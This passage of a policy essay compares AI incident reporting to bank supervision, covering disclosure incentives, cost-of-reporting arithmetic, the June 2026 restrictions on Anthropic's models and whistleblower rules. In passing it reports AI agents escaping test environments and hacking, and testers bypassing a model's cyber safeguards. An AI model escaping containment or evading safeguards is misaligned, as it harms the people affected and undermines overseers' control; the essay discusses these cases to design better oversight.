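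The Government Accountability Office (GAO) offers a better model. It audits federal agencies for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. A 1978 law gives it access to bank supervisors' records, including examination reports, and generally forbids it to identify an open bank. It can still publish its judgment of the supervisors, as it did when it released a preliminary review of Silicon Valley Bank's supervision on the same day the Federal Reserve released its own review.

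Congress could give the GAO similar access to the AI testing program, including the classified part. Its auditors could check how long each developer waited for a decision, which applicants became trusted partners, and whether models with similar scores were treated similarly. With so few developers, this evidence would rarely be enough to prove favoritism, so the auditors would also have to read officials' reasons for individual decisions. They could then publish their conclusions without the scores or the partners' names. If an agency refused to show them a file, they should be free to say so publicly.

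## Why companies cooperate or hold back

In the United States, the government gets most of its information about unreleased AI models from developers who choose to provide it. Even a company with a legal duty to report decides how hard to look for problems and how fully to describe them. Its managers will weigh how candor might hurt them against how it might help.

### Reasons to hold back

Companies worry that their secrets will reach competitors. Banks have argued against publishing full stress-test results partly because the details could reveal their portfolios and weaknesses to other banks, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2012), an early version of their paper, observes that such a leak helps competitors about as much as it hurts the bank, so society as a whole may lose little.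 A regulator may therefore care less about a company's secrets than the company does. The company can respond by sending less information, as JPMorgan and BNY reportedly did after the OCC email breach.

Reports can also help plaintiffs by showing what a company knew and when. The nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies gives those companies' lawyers a reason to put less in writing, as some bank lawyers already do.

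A company that tells the government about a dangerous capability may have its product delayed while competitors keep selling theirs. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion and filed to list its shares when the government restricted two of its models in June 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called the restrictions an existential threat to the company.

Officials might also use the information to punish the company, or might already dislike it for other reasons. Before the June restrictions, the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. After the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Anthropic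 challenged the label in court. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not about test results, but another developer could reasonably conclude that disagreeing with the administration would hurt its business.

### Reasons to cooperate

Government testers can help a developer find its mistakes. Anthropic says that in the weeks before it launched Claude Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that a developer can't easily buy elsewhere.

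Cooperative companies may also influence the rules. The largest developers have seen the White House's unpublished testing framework, though it isn't clear how much they changed it.

Government contracts are another motive to cooperate. The supply chain label, which followed a dispute over contract terms, kept Anthropic's models out of the military and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. That example shows what a company can lose, but not that sharing test results wins contracts.

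Openness may also earn a company credit with the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But publishing failures can make a company look worse than one that hides them, as happened to Anthropic in METR's list of incidents.

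Finally, companies may cooperate to avoid regulation or conflict with the White House. When leading developers made voluntary safety promises to the White House in 2023, they said the promises would last until regulations covered the same issues. A company that keeps such promises can argue that no law is needed. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the matter as saying, after the June restrictions, that "companies will not screw with the White House."

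### Prescott's model of candor

Bank supervisors have long said that bankers would be less frank if examination results were public. Edward Prescott, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, built a mathematical model of that claim. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, concluded that publishing what supervisors learn makes it more expensive for them to learn it. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain the reasoning in plain terms. It involves a bank, its supervisor and the market, meaning the investors and others who do business with the bank:

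1. The bank knows its own condition. The supervisor can't see everything and depends partly on what the bank reports.
2. The bank tells the supervisor the truth or hides the bad news.
3. The supervisor acts on what it has learned, and penalizes the bank if it catches it lying.
4. If the supervisor publishes its findings, the market reacts as well.

If what banks tell their supervisors is published, a weak bank that admits its problems has to deal with frightened investors as well as the supervisor. A healthy bank has nothing to fear from publication, so publication discourages honesty most in the banks that supervisors most need to hear from.

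Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest report would cost a weak bank $10 million in dealing with its supervisor and another $30 million in the market if the report were published. A lie would cost the bank $50 million if detected, and the supervisor detects a quarter of lies, so lying costs $12.5 million on average. The bank would therefore report honestly if the report stayed secret, but lie if the supervisor published it, because honesty would then cost $40 million. To make honesty cost less than lying while still publishing, the supervisor would have to detect more than 80% of lies or raise the cost of a detected lie above $160 million.

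Prescott also explains why banks are not allowed to publish their own ratings. Suppose four banks are rated 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 1 the best, and investors assume that any bank that hasn't published its rating is average for that group. The bank rated 1 publishes so that investors won't treat it as a 2.5. The average of the remaining three is then 3, so the bank rated 2 publishes too, followed by the bank rated 3. Everyone can now identify the worst bank, although the supervisor has published nothing. A supervisor that wants to keep ratings secret therefore has to stop banks from publishing them.

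One criticism is that the model leaves out the benefits of publication. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues that if publication makes markets and the financial system work better, the government should publish the ratings and impose heavier penalties on bankers who mislead supervisors.

Another criticism is that Prescott assumes supervisors' actions are secret. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) instead assumes that investors can see when a regulator makes a bank raise more capital. Keeping the examination secret then does little for a bank whose punishment is public, so the regulator must sometimes spare a bank that admits bad news.

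Berlin's model gives the minimum leniency a regulator must show banks that admit bad news. Suppose the regulator requires extra capital from a bank that reports good news only if its own check shows the bank is lying. If the check reveals the truth 60% of the time, a lying bank avoids the requirement 40% of the time. The regulator must therefore exempt at least 40% of the banks that admit bad news, or they will do better by lying. Investors expect this leniency and charge banks more for loans. When the check is less accurate, the regulator must be more lenient, and Berlin finds that publishing is more likely to be the better policy.

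Berlin also assumes that regulators can't impose very large penalties. If they could, he writes, they could get honest reports at almost no cost, and secrecy would always be the better policy in his model. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reaches the opposite conclusion about heavy penalties because it includes benefits of publication that Berlin's model leaves out.

Several of Prescott's assumptions may not hold for AI. A bank can't decline an examination, but an American developer can often legally say nothing. Prescott assumes a bank knows its own condition, but OpenAI took weeks to notice some of what its agents had done. The public can usually see when the government restricts a released AI model, so Berlin's version fits AI better than Prescott's.

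News that a model is dangerous can also help an AI company sell it. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, it also told customers that the model was extremely capable. A developer might willingly publish such a result but still hide an agent's escape or a weakness in its safeguards. Prescott's argument for secrecy therefore applies better to incidents and safeguards than to capability tests.

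### What a report might cost

Imagine that a developer's agent has escaped from a test environment and done minor damage. The managers have to decide whether to report it. They estimate a 5% chance that the report will leak, which would cost the company $200 million, and a 20% chance that officials will respond with an action, such as delaying a product, that costs $100 million. The expected cost of reporting is:

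0.05 × $200 million + 0.20 × $100 million = $30 million

If the company stays silent, it faces a 30% chance of a $1 million fine and gives up $5 million worth of expert help and goodwill. The expected cost of silence is:

0.30 × $1 million + $5 million = $5.3 million

A company that cared only about money would stay silent. Perfect secrecy would remove the $10 million cost of a leak, but sharing would still cost $20 million, nearly four times as much as silence. The table shows how other changes would affect the choice.

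| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $5.3 million | Silence |
| No leaks | $20 million | $5.3 million | Silence |
| No official action against companies that report | $10 million | $5.3 million | Silence |
| No leaks and no official action against companies that report | $0 | $5.3 million | Reporting |
| Officials discover 90% of unreported incidents | $30 million | $5.9 million | Silence |
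| The fine rises to $100 million | $30 million | $35 million | Reporting |
| Officials take the same $100 million action whenever they discover an unreported incident | $30 million | $35.3 million | Reporting |

Neither secrecy nor a promise of leniency is enough alone, because each removes only one of the risks of reporting. Better detection also achieves little when the fine is only $1 million, the maximum for a first violation under the California, New York and Illinois laws. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed about $83 million to make reporting cheaper than silence. A $600 million fine, which the EU could in principle impose on a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales, would be more than enough. But if the company expected a fine of only a tenth of that, silence would cost it $23 million and still be cheaper than reporting.

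The last row of the table drops the example's odd assumption that only companies that report face official action. In practice, officials who discover a hidden escape have at least as much reason to delay the product as officials who are told about one. If companies expect this delay, the government doesn't need an enormous fine to get them to report.

Smaller changes can also work in combination. Suppose better security cuts the risk of a leak to 2%, and a leniency rule cuts the risk of official action to 5%. Reporting then costs $9 million. If officials also discover half of unreported incidents and fine each company $20 million, staying silent costs $15 million.

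The managers' estimates leave out harm to other people. If the fault that let the agent escape has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage at hospitals, the expected harm is $100 million, far more than anything in the table, though real managers can't know the probabilities this precisely. The company will count that harm only if it expects to pay for it or its managers care about it. Real managers may well care, but a government shouldn't design a reporting system that works only for unusually conscientious companies.

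### The June 12 order

The Trump administration's restrictions on Anthropic are the most important recent example of what companies risk by dealing with the government. Relations had improved in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies to help them fix their software, then to about 40 more.

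Later in the spring, Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations that would also receive access, and the officials approved it. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post reported that the longer list damaged trust, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before the next release.

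On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a stronger model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5 but came with safeguards against hacking. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers test those safeguards. They found a way to get restricted information about cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too.

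Amazon also shared its report with officials, and at least five other companies called the administration that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that those five had also found a workaround. It was unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to run its tests, according to Fortune (2026).

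At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about almost everything else. The accounts below come from Anthropic's statement and from mostly unnamed people quoted by Axios, Fox Business, and Herrera and Nolan.

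| | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Officials made clear that this would be the first test of the June executive order | Anthropic told the government about the release several times, and nobody objected |
| The first contact | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | Officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not describe the threat |
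| The bypass | It gave users dangerous hacking abilities | It found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find |
| The company's response | Anthropic was reckless and dismissed the problem as isolated | Executives were in touch within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything |

Anthropic's description of the bypass has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the model questions that people defending software would normally ask. But Anthropic had given her the report. Officials may have had other evidence from the companies that called, though they did not publish any.

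Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. If the government withdraws a model whenever someone reports a bypass, developers and their testers will have a strong reason not to report them. Anthropic argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick warned that he could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also worked with the government to train a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report, though it maintained that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

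Published accounts do not show that the government punished Anthropic for sharing information. The report that prompted the order came from Amazon, so Anthropic could not have avoided the order by keeping its own test results secret. Its disclosure of the 50 extra organizations contributed to officials' distrust, but they may have objected to the additions rather than to hearing about them. The Pentagon dispute could also have contributed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell whether the government had acted out of concern for safety or dislike for the company.

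However, Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards and told officials about the release in advance, and neither step protected it. A competitor might decide such cooperation isn't worth much. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because export law was not designed for models that people use over the internet.

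The episode may also change what companies tell each other. Amazon's employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A developer that sees outside testers as possible informants could use contracts to restrict whom they tell about their findings. Governments could prevent this by making such clauses unenforceable when a tester reports a serious danger.

### GPT-5.6 and the European inquiries

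In 2026, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions*. Such requests are technically voluntary, but after the June order a developer would have had good reason to worry about refusing. OpenAI may have agreed because of that worry, because it shared the government's concern, or both, so its agreement isn't evidence that companies would cooperate without a threat behind the request.

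In Europe, Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered information about their agents' hacks and now face possible formal investigations. This doesn't show that they face investigation because they came forward. The AI Office reportedly found the documents they volunteered insufficient, so the gaps in their disclosures may have mattered more than the decision to disclose. Testing the effect of disclosure would require a comparison with a developer that hid a similar hack, but no such case is known, and any hack that stayed hidden would be missing from the comparison.

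The EU could still do more to reward companies for reporting their own violations. When national authorities set fines under the AI Act, Article 99 requires them to consider whether the company reported the violation itself. Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on developers of general-purpose models, doesn't mention self-reporting. The Commission could promise in published guidance to reduce fines for prompt and complete reports, so that companies would know in advance what they would gain by reporting a violation.

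### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House. One was to share information with governments and other companies about risks, dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had followed through.

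The commitments were divided into 30 yes-or-no questions. Four were about information sharing: whether a company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with government, whether it had joined a forum for doing so, and whether that forum covered risks. A company scored a point on a question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

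The average overall score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest overall scores.

These scores measure public evidence of what companies did, so a company that privately gave the government a full report would get no credit for it. That company might not have permission to reveal what it had shared, and publishing details of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. A government therefore can't use the study to work out how often companies broke their word. The study does show that the White House asked for promises without arranging any way to check them. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish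 a report on what they did. For sensitive material, a company could name the agency that received it and the date without revealing the contents.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which describe how each company plans to handle catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Developers could improve a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

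In many frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate." Outsiders can't easily show that a company has broken such a promise. Some companies have also weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives companies another reason to write vague ones. A law that enforces companies' promises should therefore also specify what those promises must contain.

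### Replacing banks' need for approval

An American bank can't stop dealing with its supervisors, because it needs a charter to open, deposit insurance to attract customers, and permission for many mergers. According to an article in Banking Perspectives, supervisors have so much discretion over charters that they don't have to give reasons for refusing one. A bank that lies to them this year risks a refusal later, possibly on an unrelated application.

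For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department had similar power over Anthropic, and the department obtained new commitments in return for lifting the restrictions. But Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger the order or how to satisfy the government afterward. A company in that position may tell officials what they seem to want to hear, whether or not it is true.

Legal duties could reduce this dependence by raising the penalties for withholding information. They work best for facts that a statute can name in advance, such as a break-in or a test score. The penalties would need to be much larger than those in the state laws, at least for deliberate concealment. Setting a low maximum for late or clumsy reports and a high one for hidden incidents would avoid heavily punishing companies that tried to comply.

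Companies that report honestly also need protection. The US Justice Department's criminal division has a policy of not prosecuting companies that voluntarily report their own wrongdoing, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company doesn't qualify if the authorities were already about to find out. An AI law could rule out fines for an accidental escape if the developer reports it within 72 hours of discovering it, gives officials the logs and repairs the fault. Keeping safety officials separate from enforcement officials would make the promise of no fines more believable, but only a statute could bind every agency that might otherwise punish the company.

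Too much protection for developers that report incidents would make them careless. If reporting removed every consequence, a company could save money on security and simply report each time an AI agent escaped. The law should therefore leave the company responsible for repairs and for compensating victims, and should not protect it in cases of serious injury, deliberate violations or repeated failures to fix the same fault. Officials should also remain free to stop an agent that is still dangerous. Stopping it would cost the developer money, but the purpose would be to prevent harm rather than to punish the developer for reporting.

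Whistleblowers make it riskier for a company to withhold information, because managers can't be sure it will stay secret. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices that a model has escaped may have to rely on more general laws. The EU's whistleblower protections have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

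How much whistleblower rules encourage companies to report incidents depends on the fine for hiding them. In the invented example, suppose whistleblowers double the chance that officials discover a hidden incident, from 30% to 60%. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of silence rises only from $5.3 million to $5.6 million. With a $50 million fine, it rises from $20 million to $35 million, which makes reporting cheaper. Rewards for whistleblowers also depend on the size of the fine. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million fine on an AI company would yield at most $300,000, which is little for an engineer who might lose a well-paid career.

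But employees can report only what they see, and they might all miss an incident like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found by searching old records. Reporting duties also don't require a developer to mention an engineer's vague suspicion. Bankers sometimes volunteer such doubts to bank supervisors because they need the supervisors' goodwill.

A law requiring approval to release the most capable models would come closest to recreating that dependence. Anthropic wrote on the day of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." To meet that standard, the agency approving releases would have to publish its criteria, give written reasons and let companies appeal quickly. These requirements would give it less discretion than bank supervisors have over charters, and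 companies could disagree with it without fearing for an unrelated product.
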